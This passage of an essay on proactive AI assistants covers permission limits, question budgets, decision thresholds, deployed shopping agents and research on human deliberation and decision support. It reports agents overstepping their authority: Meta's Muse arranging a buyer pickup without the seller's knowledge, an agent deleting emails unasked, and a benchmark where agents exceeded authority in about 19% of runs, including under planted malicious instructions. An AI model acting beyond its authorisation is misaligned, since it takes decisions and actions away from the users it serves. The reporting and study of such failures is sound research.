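Tang and colleagues divide what a proactive agent can do into four modes. In *silent* mode it keeps watching, and in *ask* mode it seeks information or permission. In *assist* mode it offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. In *act* mode it spends money, sends messages or otherwise changes something in the world. Drafting a letter to refuse Maya's job offer would be assisting, and sending it would be acting. They warn against treating the modes as a simple scale of increasing autonomy, since questions take effort to answer and suggestions can steer a choice.

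In this framework, permission is a hard limit. The agent keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent, or a verified change to its scope or withdrawal of it, can alter the record. If Maya has approved 20 coffee orders, the agent has good evidence that she will want the next one, but it still has no permission to place it. Before comparing expected values, the agent rules out every action she has not authorised and any action whose risk of severe harm is above a set threshold. If it doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask but not act. An assistant that followed this rule would not decline Maya's job offer without her permission, even if it were 99.9% confident that she would decline it.

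The survey also identifies a problem with learning B and C from behaviour. An agent sees the user reject a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent, it usually cannot find out whether the user would have welcomed help. If it only tries to get more suggestions accepted, it will favour moments when people readily say yes and may overlook people who need help more.

The framework is a way of analysing agents. Most existing systems implement only parts of it, and experiments have tested some of these parts separately.

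### Limiting questions

Asking takes little of a person's attention only if the assistant doesn't do it too often. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested *interruption budgets*, which cap the number of questions an agent may ask during a task. Eight language models handled customer-service tasks for simulated customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. When human annotators compared two conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which was more tiring.

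| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Loss of task score (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

With unlimited questions, the agents scored 49.4 on average. With limited questions, they kept 86% to 94% of that score, but these percentages understate the loss because the agents could get much of the score without asking anything. When they could ask only one question, they lost about half of the improvement from asking.

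The right limit depends on how much users value their attention. In these tasks, a limit was worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about two points of task score to save one unit of attention. The right limit also depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points from asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained only 5.5 points. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%.

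An agent that used up its question budget had to continue without asking anything else. Confirmations that the customer-service rules required didn't count toward the budget. An assistant with a question budget would need a similar exemption for asking permission, since it could otherwise run out of questions and decline a job without checking. The simulated customers also knew what they wanted from the start, so the experiment covers cases like Maya's coffee better than cases like her job offer.

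### Thinking harder near the threshold

An assistant also has to decide how much effort to put into each forecast. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an agent that reasons at length only when its first estimate is close to the threshold. It estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer of it. It makes the offer if the probability of acceptance is at least:

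cost of an unwanted offer / (cost of an unwanted offer + probability of need × cost of missed help)

This has the same form as Horvitz's threshold, with B replaced by the cost of missed help times the probability that the user needs help. If an unwanted offer and missed help are equally costly, the threshold is 0.53 when the user has a 90% chance of needing help and 0.83 when the chance is 20%.

Fu and colleagues tested the agent, PRISM, on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. A majority vote of three language models determined whether help was needed and likely to be welcome, and it matched human volunteers' judgments on 89% of a sample of events. About 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent trained for the same task. But PRISM used a newer underlying model, and only 27% of that model's offers were unwanted even without special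 training. PRISM's clearer improvement over the untrained model was in *recall*, the share of cases needing help that it caught, which rose from 74% to 99%.

PRISM reasoned at length in about 11% of cases, when its first estimate was within 0.1 of the threshold. This raised its F1 score, a combined measure of how many offers were wanted and how many needs the agent caught, from 83.1 to 88.2 out of 100. Reasoning at length about every case took longer and scored 86.8. This fits Horvitz's rule, since further thought can change the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. At 85% confidence, the coffee order is close enough to its 80% threshold for more reasoning to be useful.

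The experiment also shows that a calculated threshold can do worse than a fixed one when the probabilities are unreliable. Before the researchers trained the model to give calibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.5 achieved an F1 score of 80.7. A threshold calculated from the costs scored 46.8, and one that also took account of need scored 70.3.

Other systems use a threshold of 0.5. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small, fast model to decide when a language model should offer help and which files or web pages it should consider. Using this model raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models they tested, by 16.7 points on average. Better timing accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the language models received the same files and pages but made a suggestion after every event, their average score was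 3.2 points lower.

Under Horvitz's rule, setting the threshold at 0.5 means counting an unwanted suggestion as just as bad as a wanted one is good. That may be reasonable for suggestions that people can ignore. If an assistant used the same threshold for acting, it would decline Maya's job offer for her when it was 85% confident that she would decline it.

Agents are also poor at judging how much a user wants them to do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* tested nine models in simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days. Depending on the task, the user wanted the agent to prepare something quietly, suggest it or carry it out. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time, and the others ranged from 39% to 51%. Language models used as judges still rated the strongest agents highly for trustworthiness.

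### What Dots and Muse do unasked

Two large companies launched personal agents of this kind in September 2026. OpenAI calls its agents Dots, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on". According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot may notice without being asked that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It may also notice that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and check whether the shop will match the price, but it requests a refund only after the user approves.

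OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set for what their dots may do alone, and a separate check before a dot acts. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that a feature called Wallet completes purchases within ChatGPT with the user's approval.

Meta's AI agent, Muse, can book, buy and negotiate on a user's behalf, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). It can keep comparing products after the user closes the app. But *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, the user must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

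Muse's rule for purchases is a hard limit of the kind that Tang and colleagues describe. If Maya used Muse, it would have to ask before buying her coffee, however confident it was in its prediction, even where Horvitz's rule would support ordering without asking. This is less convenient for her, but many people may prefer to be asked. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

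Even when a person approves each purchase, an agent can still commit them to other things. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the case of Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto. Robb had a setting switched on that let Muse reply to buyers on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from his building. Muse's message suggested that Robb was home, but he was out, and the buyer left without the keyboard after waiting about 20 minutes.

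The setting was a *standing authorisation*, which is advance permission for an assistant to decide a class of matters. Robb expected Muse to seek approval again before anyone visited, but Muse treated permission to reply as permission to make an appointment. A hard limit on unauthorised action protects people only if they and the agent agree on what they have authorised.

### When agents exceed their authority

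*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents go beyond their instructions. In the opening example of the study, by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself while preparing the list. She loses nothing important, but the agent has made decisions that she had kept for herself.

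The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each one, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing the task and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, an agent could consult an online forum about a programming error but was not allowed to post there. The agent was technically able to take the forbidden actions, but it could complete every task without them. It could also contact a simulated user, who would refuse any proposal to exceed its authority.

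Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3.

The paper goes too far in suggesting that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents were already known to overstep, so the everyday rate could be much lower. However, they may have missed some violations, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task.

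Neither greater ability nor more careful reasoning stopped agents from exceeding their authority. They did so in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of the time when the material they were reading contained planted malicious instructions.

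Agents that consulted the user before finishing took actions the user had not authorised in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not consult the user. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, because an agent that notices the limits of its authority may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

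## What deliberation produces besides an answer

Horvitz's rule requires the probability that a person wants something done. For the coffee, 85% has a clear meaning. It is less clear what 85% measures for the job offer, because Maya has not yet formed a view of it.

Her values may already determine her answer, so that deliberating would only reveal it. The answer may instead depend on how she deliberates, or nothing may determine it until she decides. The assistant could arrive at a prediction of 85% in any of these cases, but acting on it would mean something different in each.

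### Answers that already exist

Suppose Maya has promised to look after her ill father and would never break that promise. The new job is five hours away from him, so she will refuse it once she sees where the office is. An assistant that knows about the promise and where the office is can reach the answer before she does, much as an accountant can know what someone owes in tax before they do.

Deliberation may make little difference to what people choose, even in some weighty decisions. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial in which seriously ill hospital patients considered whether they would want life-sustaining treatment in four scenarios. The researchers encouraged some patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively, and the two groups expressed much the same preferences. An earlier study of healthy people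 who imagined being ill had a similar result. But both studies compared groups, so the results would look the same if deliberation had turned some people towards treatment and an equal number away from it.

### Answers that depend on the route

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have preferences and that any equivalent way of asking will reveal the same ones. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino that contradicts this. Players considered pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

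| Bet | Odds of winning | Chips won | Odds of losing | Chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 | 1 in 12 | 24 |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 | 10 in 12 | 5 |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose the one they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

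The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. If so, asking people for a price makes them pay more attention to the money in the bets. In one later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

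Carelessness doesn't seem to be why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 14 men played for real money. They considered each choice and each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one.

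Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. His paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Maya might construct her answer in several ways. Pay may dominate her thinking if she starts by asking what salary would make her move, while distance may dominate if she starts by phoning her sister. The 85% could then mean that she would decline in 85 out of 100 ways she might plausibly deliberate. That is a legitimate forecast, and her decision on Friday would be evidence for or against it, but it doesn't describe a preference she has on Monday. An assistant that declines for her chooses the most common outcome and rules out the others.

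One objection is that people may have had a stable preference all along and made a mistake when they set the price. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments don't show whether practice uncovered the traders' real preferences or the penalties taught them to form consistent ones. Outside such markets the effect has lasted, and *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* calls it robust after more than half a century of research. Maya gets plenty of practice and feedback with coffee, but very little with job offers.

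### Choices that nothing has settled yet

In 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley was deciding whether to become Lord Shelburne's librarian. The salary was good and Shelburne would be an influential patron, but Priestley had a comfortable and productive life in Leeds, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Benjamin Franklin advised him to list the reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then find "where the balance lies". Priestley took almost six months and accepted.

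Franklin's method works only if there is a balance to find, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that sometimes there isn't one. Suppose Maya learns everything she can about both jobs and still thinks that neither is better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better job. But if the employer added $500 a year to the offer, Maya could still reasonably think that neither job is better. So the jobs were not equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and calls such options "on a par".

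When options are on a par, the reasons for each cannot settle the choice. In later work, including *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that people can then commit themselves to one option instead of tossing a coin, and that the commitment itself gives them a new reason to choose it. On this view, Maya could give herself a new reason to stay by committing to a life close to her friends. The assistant might still correctly predict which commitment she will make. But it couldn't justify declining on the grounds that she already had most reason to stay, because part of that reason would come from a commitment she hadn't yet made.

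Critics have simpler explanations for the result of the $500 test. One job may be better without Maya knowing it, in which case a small raise wouldn't remove her doubt. The philosopher John Broome suggests that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that some comparisons have no sharp answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether Chang can rule out these explanations. Ignorance is certainly the best explanation of Maya's position on Monday, when she hasn't opened the email. She would have to go through the reasons to find out whether they settle the choice.

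L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. The standard way to make a rational choice is to assign a value to each possible outcome and weight it by its probability. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't do this, because they can't know what being a parent would be like for them. Parenthood may also change what they care about, so it is unclear whether they should use the preferences they have now or the ones they would come to have. Paul suggests they ask whether they want to discover who they would become. If moving would change Maya that much, no record of her present preferences could show how she would value her new life.

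One objection is that she could ask people who have already moved. If most people like her were glad five years later that they moved, that is evidence, and an assistant may have more of it than she does. Paul replies that averages don't tell someone what an experience would be like for them, and that relying on averages alone leaves out the person's own point of view. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that decision theory can handle such choices by giving some weight to a person's past, present and future preferences. She could then calculate an answer again, but someone has to choose the weights. Paul's argument also applies only to experiences that are both new and life-changing, and moving for a job is often neither.

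### What else a week of thinking would give Maya

If Maya thought about the offer for a week and declined it, she would have reasons to give other people, such as a sister who asked why she had turned down more money. If the assistant had declined for her, she could say only that it had, or come up with an explanation afterwards, which people do easily. Johansson et al. (2013) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and they endorsed faces they had just rejected. Maya might similarly find good reasons for a refusal she never considered, and sincerely believe she had held them all along.

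If Maya had decided for herself, she would also have made a commitment. Someone who has decided to stay can renew the lease, ask for a promotion and stop wondering about the other city. If Maya finds out on Thursday that the assistant declined the offer on Monday, she is in the same position as someone who decided to stay, but she hasn't decided anything. She can still commit to her present job, but she can no longer choose it over the other one.

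Thinking about the offer would probably lead her to make fallback plans as well. She might ask what she would do if her own employer cut her post, and find that she has three months' savings and one former colleague worth calling. Those plans would be useful whether or not she took the job.

Finally, she would know when to reconsider. If she declined because of her father's illness, his recovery would be a reason to look for jobs in other cities again, but it wouldn't be if she declined because the company seemed badly run. If the job were refused without her involvement, she would have no way to tell which changes matter.

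Maya lacks all four if the assistant sends the refusal before she has thought about the offer. She can work out some of them later, but by then she has less reason to spend an evening doing so. This doesn't matter much when the choice is about coffee, because she doesn't need a fallback plan or an explanation for her sister.

### Predicting the thinking as well

A defender of anticipation can reply that an assistant could predict these things too. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* describes an AI that takes the current state of something, such as a document or an inbox, works out what the user is trying to do, and produces the state the user would have brought about with more resources. Such an AI could write Maya's explanation to her sister, her fallback plan and a list of events that should make her reconsider, all as she would have written them after a week's thought.

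The essay's range of imagined resources, from simple to strange, would apply to Maya's decision like this:

| Imagined resources | What the assistant would predict | How definite the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| An evening alone | The decision she would reach by herself | She could really do this, so there is something to check |
| A year | The decision she would reach after far more thought than anyone gives a job offer | It could happen in theory, but the offer would have expired |
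| Money and paid help | Her decision after visiting the city and seeing a careers adviser | The assistant has to guess what she would see and what the adviser would say |
| An ideal assistant that does everything | Whatever that assistant would decide | Nothing in the real world determines the right answer |

For the year of work, the essay suggests training an AI to imitate a person who has little time but can ask the AI for help. Repeating this many times approximates a large number of short-lived copies of the person consulting one another. Adding paid help makes prediction harder still, because the people the user hires would have their own aims and might deceive the user. The essay says that the last case has no "right answer", and that today's AI assistants are in roughly this position.

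The essay also accepts that predicting what someone would do on their own can never produce anything better than they could have done themselves. This is a serious problem for using the proposal on decisions like Maya's. A well-defined prediction saves her an evening but gives her no better judgment than her own, and the more the prediction is meant to improve on her judgment, the less clear it is what would make it correct. More resources would help Maya mostly by letting her find things out. A weekend in the other city might change her mind because of something that appears nowhere in her messages or calendar.

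The author tried the method on the essay itself, giving Claude Opus 4 a rough outline and samples of earlier writing and having it predict the finished text. This saved a fair amount of time, although the author had to edit heavily, combine several predictions and write some parts from scratch. But the author had already decided what to argue, whereas Maya has no outline of her decision for an assistant to fill in.

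Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that this is common, and that people often go to an AI with only an abstract goal and work out what they want along the way. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do the cleaning, then falls asleep while it carries water until the room floods. In their account, an AI that treats the first request as a complete statement of intent makes decisions the user hasn't reached yet. For example, someone might ask how to be more productive without having noticed that they are burnt out, and a list of productivity tips wouldn't address the cause.

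Knowing the user well only partly solves the problem. Jo and colleagues point out that personalisation works for general preferences, such as a liking for bullet points. It has the least evidence to draw on when a task is unfamiliar, which is also when the user is least likely to have a settled aim. Under the amplifier proposal, the assistant needs some evidence of what the user is trying to do, and for Maya's job offer there may be none. Having the assistant also predict how she would form her aim, as a defender of the proposal might suggest, would raise the same problem, because her thinking could take several routes and end in different places.

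Jo and colleagues call acting before the user has formed an intention *premature execution*, and they propose a way to measure it. For each step in a conversation, the measure multiplies three quantities, and then it adds up the results:

e × (1 − c) × B

Here e, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the AI commits to a particular action, c, also from 0 to 1, is how clear the user is about what they want, and B is how much later revision the action causes. Maya is clear about coffee, so c is close to 1 and ordering it scores almost nothing. She has no clear aim for the job, so c is close to 0 and sending the refusal scores close to B. But if she never tries to undo the refusal, B is zero. The measure would therefore miss the cases where an assistant has replaced her decision most completely.

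Jo and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and a qualitative look at two trained systems, without an experiment with users. One system often produced polished work too early, while the other tended to ask generic questions. This evidence makes it plausible that people often lack a complete intention, but it doesn't show how often, or whether they would be better off if the AI held back. Jo and colleagues admit that some users will not want to be slowed down, and that making them reflect could be paternalistic.

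### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, found a case where thinking about a choice seemed to do harm, contrary to the assumption made so far. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their choice of degree subject and their career plans. Each student then picked a poster to take home while nobody was watching.

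Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster and had hung it up, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. Before choosing, they had rated their posters at least as highly as the other students had rated theirs.

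Wilson and colleagues think the students wrote down what was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than what is appealing about a Monet. Students in the reasons group gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. They then adopted the opinion their reasons implied and chose accordingly. Once they had the poster at home, the reasons faded and their usual taste returned.

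The details only partly support this explanation. Students who gave reasons but still took a painting were, on average, less happy than the others who took one, though the two groups should have been equally happy if the harm came from choosing the wrong poster. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, the students' own choices determined which group they fell into. The researchers also say they are not attacking introspection in general. The effect was strongest among students who had taken few art courses, and the researchers would not expect it for something like a can opener, where the reasons people can state are probably the ones that determine their preference.

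Related studies have had mixed results. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reported that when students analysed why they liked certain strawberry jams, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who had not given reasons. The MIT Press Reader notes that most of the students had tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been struggling to remember the flavours. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is far too few students to settle the matter.

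There is weaker evidence for a bolder claim, made by some psychologists, that people make better complex choices when a puzzle distracts them than when they deliberate. In an early experiment with imaginary cars, 60% of distracted participants picked the best one, against 25% of those who had deliberated. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the test with 399 students, under the conditions that the claim's supporters considered most favourable, and found no benefit from distraction. They also found that the earlier positive results came only from small studies. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, analysed data from 822 people and found the effect in two of three experiments.

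These later experiments compared deliberation with distraction and did not repeat the poster study, so they leave open whether putting reasons into words can mislead people about their own taste. But the poster study was small, and each student made only one choice. Nieuwenstein and colleagues blame that combination for unreliable results in the distraction experiments. The poster study's finding is most plausible for choices like the one it tested. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* uses it as an example of deliberation doing harm where a person's immediate feeling is a good guide, as it is for a picture meant only to please its owner.

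Maya needs more from a job than a good first impression, and her immediate feeling about a subject line is poor evidence of what working there would be like. The study does give her a reason to be careful with lists, since salary and rent are easier to write down than how she felt when she met the team. It doesn't give the assistant a reason to choose for her, because every student in it chose their own poster. A more accurate forecast wouldn't have avoided the problem either, because an assistant that perfectly predicted what the students would choose after analysing their reasons would have given 8 of the 22 a humorous poster.

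## How an assistant can support deliberation, and how support fails

Writing down reasons seems to have led some students to choose posters they later liked less, so an assistant can't help Maya just by asking her for a list of pros and cons. It has to choose what to ask, what to tell her and when to stop. Its forecast that she will probably decline can guide all three choices, even if it never acts on the forecast.

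### From a subject line to a decision

Suppose the assistant helps Maya with the offer over a week. It first helps her state the question. "Should I take this job?" is narrower than "What do I want to be doing in two years?", and she might answer them differently. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a set of draft rules from a research group, describes a similar case in which a product manager at a bank feels an "itch" to do something else and asks for options. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists a few, then asks what is causing the itch, because boredom, low pay and a lack of meaning call for different changes.

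At this stage, the assistant can use the forecast as a reason not to treat the offer as routine. Maya usually turns recruiters down, but this offer may look more like the few that interested her. The assistant has no reason to show her the 85% yet, because she hasn't read the email and would see a predicted answer before she had considered the offer.

The assistant then looks for more options. Maya could ask to start in six months, work from home for part of the week, or visit the office before answering. The forecast helps the assistant guess which of these she would miss on her own, so it can suggest them. It should keep each suggestion small. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) treats the effort of judging a proposal as something the assistant should plan around, since people can't make good use of proposals that are too complex to assess. Maya can judge three one-line options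 in a minute, but a 12-page relocation plan would take her an evening.

The assistant can work out which facts to look into by rerunning its forecast with one fact changed at a time. Suppose that permission to work from home three days a week would cut the probability that she declines the job from 85% to 55%, while a gym in the building would cut it only to 84%. The assistant should find out about home working first, because that fact is much more likely to change her decision. But if it looks only for facts that make her less likely to decline, it will be arguing for the job. It should also look for facts that would make her more likely to decline. It should tell her how it chose the facts, which is more important for her to know than the probability.

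By Wednesday, Maya is leaning towards no because she would lose touch with her friends. The assistant can test that reason. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) calls a premise "load-bearing" if the decision depends on it. In the paper's example, a physics teacher is about to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85% on routine exercises. The load-bearing premise is that the score shows that the student understands the material, and the teacher can easily test this by asking the student to explain the idea. Maya's load-bearing premise is that she sees her friends often now. Her calendar might show that she has met them only twice in three months.

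The forecast is also useful here if it differs from her own leaning. If she were leaning towards yes, the assistant could look up why it had predicted a no, and point out that she refused two jobs last year because of weekend work, which this one also involves. She can check and answer that reason more easily than a bare "you will probably decline".

Then the assistant should let her settle it. If she asks what it expected, it can suggest that she write down her own answer first. Once she has decided, it can help her record her choice, the premises she relied on and what would make her reconsider. It can also show her the forecast, which can no longer affect this decision. Comparing the forecast with her reasons may teach the assistant something even when the forecast was right, because if she declined for a reason missing from its data, it predicted her choice without understanding it.

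No experiment has tested this whole sequence, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

### Advice that the person can refuse

The simplest way to leave a decision with someone is to make suggestions and let them act. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, used computer simulations to compare this with automation. In one task, a simulated traveller chose from 100 sights to plan a day trip. The assistant didn't know the traveller's tastes. It suggested one change at a time, saw what the traveller did, and updated its estimate of those tastes and of any biases, such as refusing to consider sights more than 500 metres from the current route. Most of the assistants it was compared with learned the traveller's tastes by watching or by asking which of two trips was better, and then planned the trip themselves.

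Across 75 simulated trips, advice produced better plans than any other method after at least 18 interactions with the traveller. With fewer interactions, advice was at a disadvantage because the traveller had to add each sight personally. A hybrid that could either advise or change the plan directly outperformed those methods after only eight interactions, but the traveller could not stop it from making a bad change.

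The second task was managing the stock of three products over 50 rounds.

| Who made the decisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulated manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, after watching the manager for 10 rounds | 165.6 |
| Manager and assistant, in the hybrid version | 175.0 |
| Manager with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knew the manager's goal exactly | 187.6 |

Automation worked slightly better than advice when the assistant knew exactly what the manager wanted, and clearly worse when it had to guess. De Peuter and Kaski's main explanation is that a person can reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm, but an automated action takes effect at once.

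The simulation partly built in this advantage. When the assistant made a suggestion, the simulated person switched to it with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much better the suggestion looks than the person's own idea, and β is how sensitive the person is to the difference. An equally good suggestion succeeds half the time, and one that looks much worse almost never does. Real people are often worse at rejecting bad advice. The simulated people also had a fixed goal from the start, even though they couldn't describe it, so they were more like someone buying coffee than like Maya on Monday.

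### Evidence without a recommendation

Most decision-support software recommends an answer and then explains it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that it should instead help people examine their own hypotheses. In this approach, called *evaluative AI*, the software gives evidence for and against each possibility and recommends none. If Maya suspected that she would be lonely in the new city, the assistant would show her the evidence for and against this without revealing its forecast.

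*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw evidence for and against each price, also without the prediction. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
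|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Showing people evidence on every option made them much less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI, and only somewhat more likely to be wrong when the AI was right. Their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better than in the other groups, and they took no longer.

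A more accurate AI would change the balance. If the AI were right 85% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, hiding its prediction would stop people from following about three wrong answers in every 100 cases, but would make them miss about six right ones. The evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price when the price was actually high, and every participant in that group whose written reasoning the researchers analysed chose medium.

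In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw a recommendation, saw only evidence or worked without AI. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation, and knowing more about the task did not protect people from it. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

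That extra effort may put people off. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests evaluative AI for important decisions when there is time to explore. Making evidence easy to reach seems to help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open source documents beside an AI's claim, and about two-thirds opened every one. When people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues propose going further by having several AI models with different sources argue over the hypotheses, but they have not yet tested this on users.

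House prices and word puzzles have correct answers, so someone who disagrees with a correct prediction about them is mistaken. Maya's decision about the job may not have one, and if she goes against the forecast of her choice, the forecast was wrong. These experiments therefore show that people think more independently when they see evidence without a recommendation, but not that they make better personal decisions.

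### Answering before the machine does

An assistant can also delay its answer until the person has had time to think. Designers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of several forcing designs, such as having to wait for the suggestion.

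| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The forcing designs removed some of the harm from bad suggestions and kept the benefit of good ones, but people with no AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. The figures combine all the forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show that answering first works better than waiting.

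*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier findings that when designs forced people to think, they often saw the most effective ones as frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues' own figures are milder. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference was not statistically significant. More worryingly, the people who trusted the AI most, and most wanted to keep using it, did worst when it was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they liked could end up with one that left them easier to mislead.

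Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought got better at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, while people who enjoy it less improved only at choosing the ingredient to remove.

The main lesson for Maya is that she can say which way she is leaning, and why, before the assistant offers any comparison. One study can't show how well this would carry over from choosing dinner to choosing a career, and Maya will take days to decide, while the participants took seconds.

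### Asking questions

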